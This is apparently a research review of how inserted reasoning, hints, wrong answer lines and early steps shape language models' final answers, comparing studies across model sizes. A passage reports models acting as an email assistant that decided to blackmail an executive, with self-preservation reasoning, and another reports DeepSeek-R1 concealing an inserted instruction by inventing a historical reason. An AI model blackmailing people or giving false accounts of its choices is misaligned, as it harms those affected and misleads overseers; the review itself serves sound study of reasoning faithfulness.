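| First step | Last step gives 24 | Answers 24 if the last step gives 24 | Answers 24 if the last step gives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 95% | 98% | 4% |
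| 4 × 9 = 32 | 20% | 96% | 2% |

In a continued chain, the probability of a correct answer is

$$0.95\times0.98+0.05\times0.04=0.933$$

after the correct first step, and

$$0.20\times0.96+0.80\times0.02=0.208$$

after the mistaken one. The mistake costs 72.5 percentage points. In a fixed chain that already ends with 36 − 12 = 24, the same mistake costs only 2 points, from 98% to 96%. The model can't rewrite the last step, so the fixed chain blocks the downstream effect.

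This imaginary model almost always answers with the result of its last step, yet its first step has a very large influence on the answer. Early text can therefore strongly affect the answer when a model continues the chain from it, even if the model takes its answer from the end of the chain.

The model's initial leaning can have the same effect. Wan and colleagues estimated this leaning from the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to the answer options before any reasoning. On commonsense questions, the model's accuracy with chain-of-thought fell steadily as it leaned more strongly towards a wrong option. The share of its final answers that matched its reasoning changed much less, with four other models voting on which answer the reasoning supported. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while the model was writing its reasoning.

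### How much does the first step influence the conclusion?

Liao and colleagues claim that the first reasoning step has the greatest influence on the final answer. They divide chains at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, so their first step is everything before the first use of that word. The 53 flawed first steps they collected from R1-Qwen-7B averaged 1,355 tokens, which is long enough to contain a whole attempt at the problem, including an answer.

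To compare steps, they used 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sampled 64 chains per question from R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. A separate model converted each step, and the conclusion that followed the thinking section, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two such lists $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

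The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and similarity gradually declined over later steps. Part of this pattern probably comes from the way models write. A first step usually restates the problem, and so does the conclusion in Liao and colleagues' sample, which begins by listing the side lengths of a triangle. Later steps that try other approaches have less reason to repeat those details. The first step and the conclusion could therefore be similar even if the first step had no effect on the answer.

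To check whether length explained the result, Liao and colleagues divided the chains into chunks as long as the first step, and the pattern remained. This doesn't rule out an effect from restating the problem, because the first chunk still contains the restatement. A better control would compare each first step with a conclusion from another chain that answered the same question differently. If the similarity were just as high, it would reflect the subject of the question.

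They then ran two more tests, which they call ablations. In one, they closed the thinking section after the first step, recorded the model's immediate answer, and compared it with the answer from the full chain. They used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. R1-Qwen-7B had 38 such questions, and its final accuracy on them was on average 40% lower when the first-step answer was wrong. The correlation between the correctness of the two answers was 0.60.

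Difficult questions could make both answers wrong, so the answers could correlate without one influencing the other. Liao and colleagues partly ruled this out by grouping the questions by difficulty. The drop was 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest. Still, the model's initial leaning could affect both answers, and the test didn't change the first step to see what would follow. Koh and colleagues also identified a risk that a model may keep reasoning after the marker inserted to close its thinking section early, so some of the answers attributed to the first step may depend on additional reasoning.

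In the other ablation, Liao and colleagues did change the text. They took the conclusion of a successful chain, removed the formatted final answer and any sentences that directly revealed it, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain. In one version, they changed the remaining correct number by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy with correct number | Accuracy with altered number | Difference |
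|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | −66.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | −34.4 points |

These effects are large, but they don't show that the first step matters more than later ones. The inserted text was a finished solution, and in the published sample it still states the result. It finds that *m* is 100 and *n* is 13, then gives their sum as 113 in the correct version and 103 in the altered one. When the model resumes, the wrong sum is at the end of the text so far, although it will be near the start of the completed chain. No condition places the same text later, so the test doesn't measure a position effect.

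The wrong number persisted through further reasoning, unlike the hint in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. One possible reason is that the model in that experiment had already reached the correct answer in its own chain before the hint appeared. The amount of further reasoning may also matter. After the altered number, R1-Qwen-7B generated about 1,120 tokens and Qwen3-8B about 8,090. Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy but also abandoned the correct number more often, as might be expected if it reconsiders more.

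Real mistakes had smaller effects. Liao and colleagues gave eight models 53 flawed first steps from a test set called LaBoR. They had kept only steps from which R1-Qwen-7B and a related 14-billion-parameter model both failed to recover. Compared with starting from the question alone, most models lost 3.7 to 11.4 points, or about two to six questions, while Qwen3-235B lost nothing.

The contrast with the altered number is partly due to different baselines. In LaBoR, the baseline is a model that writes its own first step, which may also be wrong, whereas in the ablation it is a model that has just received a correct solution. The 66-point drop for R1-Qwen-7B therefore combines the harm from a wrong number with the loss of help from a correct one. Separating the two would require the model's accuracy with no inserted text.

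Early reasoning helps predict whether a chain will succeed. Liao and colleagues used a reward model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, to score the first 512 tokens of 64 chains per question, and finished only the highest-scoring 16. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, and required less than 30% of the tokens. Selection worked less well with 256 tokens, and they attribute this to such short openings containing too little reasoning to judge.

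### How a hint's influence accumulates

A hint in the question can affect many small choices in the reasoning, whereas the wrong number in Liao and colleagues' altered chains appears all at once. The transplant experiment in *Thought Branches* measured how those small choices add up by having a model continue parts of hinted chains without seeing the hint. The researchers kept only questions where the hint named a wrong answer and made that answer more common by over 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

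They sampled 100 continuations after each sentence of the transplanted chain. If $h_i$ is the share that end in the hinted answer after $i$ sentences, sentence $i$ changes that share by $h_i-h_{i-1}$. Over a chain of $N$ sentences, these changes add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-h_{i-1})=h_N-h_0.$$

The selection of chains largely determines the total increase in the share of hinted answers, because $h_0$ is the rate without a hint and by the end the model has read a chain that reached the hinted answer. The shape of the increase is more informative. The share would jump near the start if the opening decided the answer, or near the end if only the final line mattered. The researchers usually found a gradual rise, which fits neither pattern.

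With 100 continuations at each length, this method can miss small jumps. The standard error can reach 5 percentage points for one share and about 7 for the difference between two neighbouring shares. A sudden rise of 50 points would still be obvious.

This gradual increase is evidence against the claim that the first step usually decides the answer, at least for these hinted questions. It isn't evidence that each sentence has equal weight at the readout, because each longer opening leaves the model less reasoning to write and also puts a new sentence last, so direct and downstream effects change together.

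The same method produced a result that seems to contradict Garcia's finding that a wrong answer line often overrode correct steps. In a separate task, Qwen3-8B read job applications and decided whether to offer an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but the researchers found that it had a minuscule causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

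Both findings can be true because they compare different things. An answer line can add little when it says what the model was already about to say, and still have a large effect when an experimenter changes it. Suppose 98% of continuations already end in "no", and the model then writes a line saying the answer is no, which raises the share to 99%. The line's effect is 1 percentage point, but replacing it with "the answer is yes" could still change the answer in most trials.

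Deleting an early sentence can also make it seem less important than it is, because the model may express the same idea later. The researchers examined this in chains where models, acting as a company's email assistant, decided to blackmail an executive. When they replaced a sentence and sampled new continuations, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they considered only continuations in which the sentence's content never reappeared, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the others, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. Anyone who tests an opening sentence by deleting it should therefore check whether its content reappears.

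### Does it matter where an instruction enters the model's text?

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* reports another continued-chain test, which used 50 list requests. One request asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the researchers inserted an instruction to leave out Einstein. The "plausible" reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the "extreme" reason was hatred of humans. The table gives the share of responses that still included the item the instruction said to leave out.

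| Model | No instruction | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The share fell by 56.1 to 92.7 points. The paper's text gives a range of 73 to 92 points, which leaves out the smaller drop for DeepSeek-R1 when the reason was plausible.

In the illustrated example, the model restates the request and begins to consider the usual names before the instruction appears, then continues reasoning and makes its selection. The instruction can therefore affect the answer by changing which names the model considers next. The experiment doesn't test the same instruction at the end of the chain for comparison. These requests also have no single correct answer that further reasoning could recover, so the drops don't show how strongly an early wrong number would affect a mathematics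 problem.

An appendix compares different places to insert an instruction, but not different positions within the chain of thought. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same instruction to omit Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt (background instructions that precede the conversation) or the thinking section. The model left Lincoln out in all three cases.

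In its reasoning, the model attributed the instruction to the user in the first case, to "the assistant's think section" in the second and to its own decision in the third. When the researchers asked why Lincoln was missing, it disclosed the instruction only in the first case. In the other two, it invented a historical reason.

The instruction succeeds in all three places, from the system prompt, where it is furthest from the answer, to the thinking section, where it is closest. But the instruction is extremely forceful, so these results can't rule out a smaller effect of distance. The study is also qualitative and tests only one question on one model. It provides some evidence about how a model explains its choices, and almost none about recency bias.

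### How much of the answer is available after the first step?

Garcia's stopping test interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B during their reasoning, using 200 GSM8K problems for each model. In a separate version on 100 problems, Garcia supplied progressively longer parts of a correct chain. The table gives the accuracy of the immediate answers.

| Reasoning available | Qwen 2.5-3B, own chain | Qwen 2.5-7B, own chain | Supplied correct chain |
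|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1 step | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 steps | 14% | 8% | 27% |
| 3 steps | 27% | 14% | 53% |
| 4 steps | 24% | 16% | 77% |
| Complete | 56% | 49% | 99% |

After one step, the 3-billion-parameter model could give 3.5% of the answers it eventually got right, and the 7-billion-parameter model could give 4.1%. Each figure represents about four problems. Garcia's "under 5%" describes the observed rates, but the true rates could be higher, since the 95% confidence intervals extend to 8.8% and 10.0%.

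An early step can influence the answer long before the answer becomes available. In the pen problem, a model stopped after 4 × 9 = 36 might fail because it hasn't yet calculated that 24 pens remain. But if the model writes 32 instead of 36, every later calculation that relies on that result will be wrong. The stopping test measures how soon the answer becomes available, so a late answer doesn't show that early steps matter less than later ones.

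The results also don't conflict with the correlation Liao and colleagues found, because Garcia's first step is usually one calculation in a short solution, whereas Liao's can be more than a thousand tokens of competition mathematics.

### Chains that depend on their opening

The strongest evidence that early text matters at the readout comes from Garcia's synthetic word problems, whose chains define the quantities early and never state the answer. A similar version of the pen problem might begin "Let B = 4 and P = 9" and later say "Multiply B by P and subtract the pens sold." If B were 5, the answer would change even though the later instruction stayed the same.

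Garcia supplied complete chains for 60 problems and corrupted one third of each chain at a time. These are the models' accuracies.

| Part corrupted | Phi-3-mini | Qwen 2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 18.3% |
| First third | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Middle third | 71.7% | 5.0% |
| Last third | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| Question only, no chain | 23.3% | 8.3% |

For Phi-3-mini, corrupting the opening caused a drop of 76.7 points (95% interval 65.0 to 86.7). The drops of 8.3 and 10.0 points for the middle and last thirds weren't statistically significant. Qwen 2.5-3B was similarly vulnerable to corruption at the start, but its results are weak evidence because it didn't pass the question-only control on these problems.

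The chain was fixed in this test, so Phi-3-mini couldn't rewrite the later steps. It did worse with that opening (2 correct answers out of 60) than with no chain (14 out of 60), which suggests that it used the false quantities instead of returning to the question. A careful reader who followed the steps would also get the wrong answer, so the drop here is a sign that the model was using the reasoning.

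Garcia takes these results as support for the claim that corruption does the most damage where a chain states its answer. But the openings of these chains define quantities and don't state the answer. The results better fit a broader explanation, that corruption does the most damage where the chain contains information the model needs and can't easily find elsewhere. An answer line often contains everything the model needs to give its final answer. Without one, the model may need the definitions at the start.

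Garcia designed the synthetic chains to make the opening important, so they show only that it can matter, not that it usually does. On ordinary GSM8K chains without an answer line, corrupting the first third barely affected Qwen 2.5-3B. Even on the synthetic chains, that model usually followed a wrong answer line when Garcia added one at the end.

The Phi-3-mini result conflicts with plain recency, but not with the narrower claim that a *stated answer* has more influence at the end, because these chains state no answer. It also doesn't contradict Liu's finding that accuracy jumped when the step with the correct answer came last.

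The stopping test measures when the answer becomes available. The experiments with altered openings, transplanted sentences and inserted instructions measure the total influence of early text when the model still writes its own ending.

An experiment could separate the opening's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning that follows. The experimenter would let a model continue from Liao and colleagues' correct and altered openings, then swap the openings while keeping each continuation fixed. If the answer still followed the continuation, the opening would have acted mainly through the reasoning it produced. If the answer changed with the opening, the early text would have a strong direct effect even with a conclusion at the end.

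## Which models and tasks resist a wrong conclusion?

Small models usually follow a wrong answer placed at the end of correct reasoning, but some larger ones hardly ever do. Garcia ran the same test on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the number before the B in a model's name). Some runs stated the wrong answer plainly, as in "The answer is 26", and others used stronger wording.

| Model | Problems | Wording | Followed the wrong line | Answered correctly |
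|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | Unclear | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 200 | Strong | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | Strong | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | Strong | 98% | 2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 100 | Plain | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | Strong | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | Strong | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | Plain | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | Plain | 1% | 94% |

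A low rate in the fourth column doesn't always mean a model resisted. Phi-3-mini followed the wrong line less than half the time, but it never gave the correct answer, and it scored only 33% when the line was *correct*. Phi-4 gave a third answer in 31% of trials. The two Qwen3 models and Qwen 2.5-32B were almost always right when they didn't follow the line.

The 100% rate for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on ignoring minus signs. The rate is 30% if only exact matches count, because in the other trials the model gave the negative of the number in the line. Ignoring the sign seems reasonable, since the digits match the line every time and accuracy is zero either way.

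### How regular is the decline with size?

The rows show the share of trials in which each model followed the wrong line. They differ in wording, number of problems and model family, so comparisons within the Qwen 2.5 family are fairer.

| Model | Plain wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | not reported |

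Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the rate stays about the same with the plain wording and rises with the strong one. It then falls sharply between 7 and 14 billion with either wording. The further drop from 6% to 1% is five problems in 100, which chance could explain.

The smallest Qwen model is therefore probably less resistant than it looks in the first table. Much of the gap between its 63% and Qwen 2.5-7B's 100% may come from the wording. Even the matched comparison is uncertain, because Garcia gives conflicting accounts of which wording the 500-problem test used.

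Models of the same size also differ widely. Phi-4 followed the plain line five times as often as Qwen 2.5-14B, and Qwen3-14B followed the strong line nearly three times as often as Qwen 2.5-14B. Within the Qwen3 family, though, the rate for the strong line fell from 73% at 8 billion parameters to 48% at 14 billion. When Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately, correct steps reduced how often Qwen3-8B followed a wrong line from 92% to 65%, a drop of 27 points. The drop was 39 points for Qwen 2.5-3B, a much smaller model.

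Garcia describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. That holds for Qwen 2.5 from 7 billion parameters upwards, but the full results show only that the largest models tested resist much better than most of the smaller ones. Size may not be the only cause because, as Garcia notes, developers often give larger models more of the kind of training that could teach them to doubt a wrong statement.

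A large model could also ignore the wrong line because it doesn't need the chain. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 30% of the problems correctly from the question alone, so Garcia looked separately at the 70 problems it couldn't answer that way. The model followed the wrong line on one of them and answered 93% correctly, which means it must have used the steps.

The 7B and 32B models seem to differ in what they do when the steps and the answer line disagree. The ability to finish the calculation doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5-7B was right on 99% of its 200 problems without an answer line, if the sign is again ignored. When the strongly worded line was present, the model followed it on all 200.

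Garcia also claims that at 32 billion parameters, the position of the stated answer in a chain no longer affects the results of corruption tests. As evidence, Garcia reports that corrupting any third of the chain lowered Qwen 2.5-32B's score by at most 2 points. But those chains had no answer line, and smaller models also lose little without one. Corrupting the last third lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's score by 2 points without the line and 17 points with it. Supporting the claim would require a corruption test of the 32B model with the answer line in place, which Garcia doesn't report.

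### Two results for the same model

Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 59% to 100% of Garcia's trials but copied a wrong last number in only 9.5% of Liu's. With 200 problems, the 95% confidence interval for Liu's figure is about 6% to 14%, so chance can't account for the gap.

Both studies put a wrong answer at the end of a solution to a GSM8K problem and have the model answer immediately. Garcia replaces the line that states the correct answer, while Liu keeps the correct answer in the chain and adds a wrong one after it. In the pen problem, Garcia's version would end "36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 26", and Liu's might end "36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 24. Therefore, the answer is 26".

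The contrast suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can reject a wrong conclusion if the chain also contains a competing conclusion that the steps support, but adopts the wrong conclusion when it is the only one stated.

Several of Liu's other results fit this explanation. When Liu altered every number in the chain, including the correct answer, Qwen 2.5-7B was right on 1% of problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 0.6%, although each can solve about 90% of them unaided. When Liu altered the other numbers but kept the correct answer, Qwen scored 95% and Llama about 80%. Models of this size thus seem to resist a wrong conclusion by choosing among the answers in the chain, not by solving the problem again.

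Llama-3.1-8B's answers also seem to depend partly on whether the steps support the stated answer. With the correct answer present in both cases, the model scored almost 20 points higher when the steps were correct than when Liu had altered them. Correct steps added 5 points for Qwen 2.5-7B and less than half a point for Llama-3.2-1B.

Among the smaller models, Gemma likewise resisted a wrong number mainly when the correct one was still in the chain, while the other two usually copied the wrong number either way. Having the correct number in the chain therefore helps some models much more than others, and size alone doesn't determine which.

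Garcia's results for Qwen 2.5-14B also fit the explanation. The model rarely followed a wrong line after correct steps, whose last calculation usually contains the correct result. It lost 17 points when Garcia corrupted the whole last third of the reasoning, because that usually removes the correct result as well.

However, Garcia's chains usually still contain the correct number in their last calculation, so Qwen 2.5-7B has an alternative to the wrong conclusion there too. Garcia removes the sentence that presents that number as the answer, and it isn't clear whether Liu's chains contain such a sentence. If Liu used human-written solutions that stop at the last calculation, the two sets of chains would end in almost the same way, and something else would have to explain the gap.

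Scoring might explain part of the difference between Garcia's and Liu's results. An exact-match rule cuts Garcia's rate for the strongly worded line from 100% to 30%, and Liu doesn't mention correcting for minus signs. Liu reports how often Qwen 2.5-7B copied the wrong number but not how often it gave the correct one, so some of the remaining answers could be negatives or other errors. The two studies also chose their problems and wrong numbers differently, and Liu's solutions are followed by four hash signs.

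The choice of wrong number can matter a lot. Llama-3.1-8B copied it in 4.5% to 31.7% of trials across two conditions. The number differed from the correct answer by 1 in one condition and was random in the other. Liu tested only two models of this size and treats the results as preliminary.

An experiment could test the rival-answer explanation directly by giving Qwen 2.5-7B the same problems with each of the following endings, while keeping the request, the wording of the wrong line and the scoring fixed.

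| Ending of the chain | Where the correct answer appears |
|---|---|
| 36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 24. The answer is 26. | In the calculation and in a stated answer |
| 36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 26. | In the calculation only |
| Subtract the 12 pens sold. The answer is 26. | Nowhere, but one calculation would give it |
| 36 − 12 = 26. The answer is 26. | Nowhere, and the calculation supports 26 |

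If the model resists the wrong line only when the reasoning also states a competing answer, it should start following that line once "The answer is 24" is removed. If the number in the calculation is enough, the model should rarely follow the wrong line until that number is removed too. If removing the stated answer makes no difference, the difference between the two studies' results must have another cause.

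Another version could end "36 − 12 = 24. The answer is 25. The answer is 26". Both stated answers are wrong, so a model that goes by the earlier statement would answer 25, and a model that checks the statements against the steps would answer 24.

### Subjects

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that resistance depends on the subject. They grouped the MMLU questions into eight fields and found that models followed the late hint less often in mathematics and logic than in the other fields. Larger models also followed it less often, including within the same model family. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is more robust because each step can be verified.

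Like Qwen 2.5-3B, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong line more often on commonsense questions than on arithmetic in Garcia's results. It did so on 66% of 150 commonsense questions and, with the plain arithmetic line, on 59% of 100 arithmetic problems, a gap that chance could easily produce. The strong line raised the arithmetic rate to 100%, so the line's wording affected the rate more than the subject did.

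Wang and colleagues found that larger models follow hints less often, which they interpret as greater reliance on reasoning. But larger models may also have memorized more exam answers, and so could ignore the hint without using their reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models were less likely to give a false answer implanted by fine-tuning. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized the correct answer more strongly might resist both the hint and the implanted answer.

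A question-only control for each model would help. Wang and colleagues report a similar, separate check, in which accuracy was 26.1% without a chain and 71.3% with one. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the chain was clearly necessary there. However, they don't name the model, and the result may not hold for the largest models.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Wang and colleagues also found that distilled models followed hints more often than models they class as trained by reinforcement learning. However, the two groups also differ in model family, since the distilled models are R1-Llama and R1-Qwen and the reinforcement-learning models are Qwen3 and Phi4. In the position test, Phi4-mini and Qwen3-8B, both from the reinforcement-learning group, differed by 19 points when the hint came last, almost as much as the 22-point gap between Phi4-mini and the distilled R1-Llama-8B.

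Training the same model in different ways gives a cleaner comparison. Wang and colleagues trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions. The methods included supervised fine-tuning on correct answers without reasoning, reinforcement learning, and their own variant, FARL, which adds a step after each round of reinforcement learning to make the model forget memorised answers. They then tested the models with a late hint that conflicted with an implanted false answer.

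| Model and training | Followed the hint | Gave the implanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, no further training | 0.762 | 0.059 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.735 | 0.073 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.356 | 0.231 |
| FARL | 0.295 | 0.201 |
| R1-Llama-8B, no further training | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.392 | 0.311 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.262 |
| FARL | 0.197 | 0.234 |

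Reinforcement learning cut hint-following by 41 points in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 points in R1-Llama-8B. Each model was compared with itself before and after this training, so model family can't explain the drops. Family still matters, though, because the two models differed by 38 points before the training, even though both had learned from the same teacher.

The drop for R1-Qwen-7B doesn't mean that the model became resistant to wrong answers in general. Its rate of giving the implanted answer rose by 17 points, so some of the influence may have shifted from the hint to the false memory. Combining the two rates gives 0.821 before training, 0.587 after reinforcement learning and 0.496 after FARL, an overall reduction of 39.6%. Wang and colleagues say that FARL reduced the overall rate by 60.4%, but that is the share that remained.

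The paper doesn't report how many questions these rates are based on. The large drop for R1-Qwen-7B would be much bigger than chance would explain, even on just the 147 validation questions. The extra 6 points from FARL could be due to chance on a set that small, but would be convincing on the full set of 1,500.

If the test included training questions, the models could have resisted the hint because they had learned the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes this less likely, since it taught correct answers directly and hardly changed hint-following. In R1-Llama-8B, it raised accuracy on mathematics and logic by 6 points, while hint-following rose slightly. Reinforcement learning also made both models' responses longer, so some of the improvement could come from more checking if the test allowed reasoning after the hint.

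The effect of distillation is less consistent. Garcia compares the 98% for R1-Qwen-7B with the 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B and sees no sign that learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning protected the model. But those rates come from different wordings. With the plain line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong conclusion only 59% of the time, so the distilled model was much easier to mislead.

Distillation may not be the cause, however. DeepSeek built R1-Qwen-7B on a mathematics model, Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, rather than on the instruction-tuned model in Garcia's comparison. The distilled model might therefore lack the resistance that instruction tuning seemed to add to Qwen 2.5-7B.

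Liu found the opposite difference among smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B copied the wrong number in 71% of trials, compared with 88% to 95% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. Neither study compared a distilled model with the exact model it came from, as a test of distillation would require.

### Frontier models

Neither Garcia nor Wang and colleagues tested a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and Liu's largest had 8 billion. Garcia left out closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini because their standard system prompts often prevent the experimenter from inserting a conflicting chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* excluded closed models because their thinking tokens aren't public.

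Experimenters who can't edit a model's thinking section can put altered reasoning in the prompt instead, as Cui and colleagues did with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. But a model may treat reasoning in a prompt differently from text in its own thinking section. These studies therefore don't show whether a wrong conclusion inserted into the model's own reasoning would change the answers of current closed frontier models.

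DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were the largest open models tested with inserted reasoning, in the experiment that told models to leave an expected item out of a list. Larger models were not clearly more resistant in that experiment, since Qwen3-235B followed the inserted instruction about as often as Qwen3-8B, which is almost 30 times smaller.

This is consistent with the decline that Garcia found. In the list task, nothing in the model's earlier reasoning shows that leaving out Einstein is a mistake, whereas the steps in Garcia's chains contradict the wrong line. Larger models may resist a wrong conclusion only when the rest of the chain gives them a reason to reject it.
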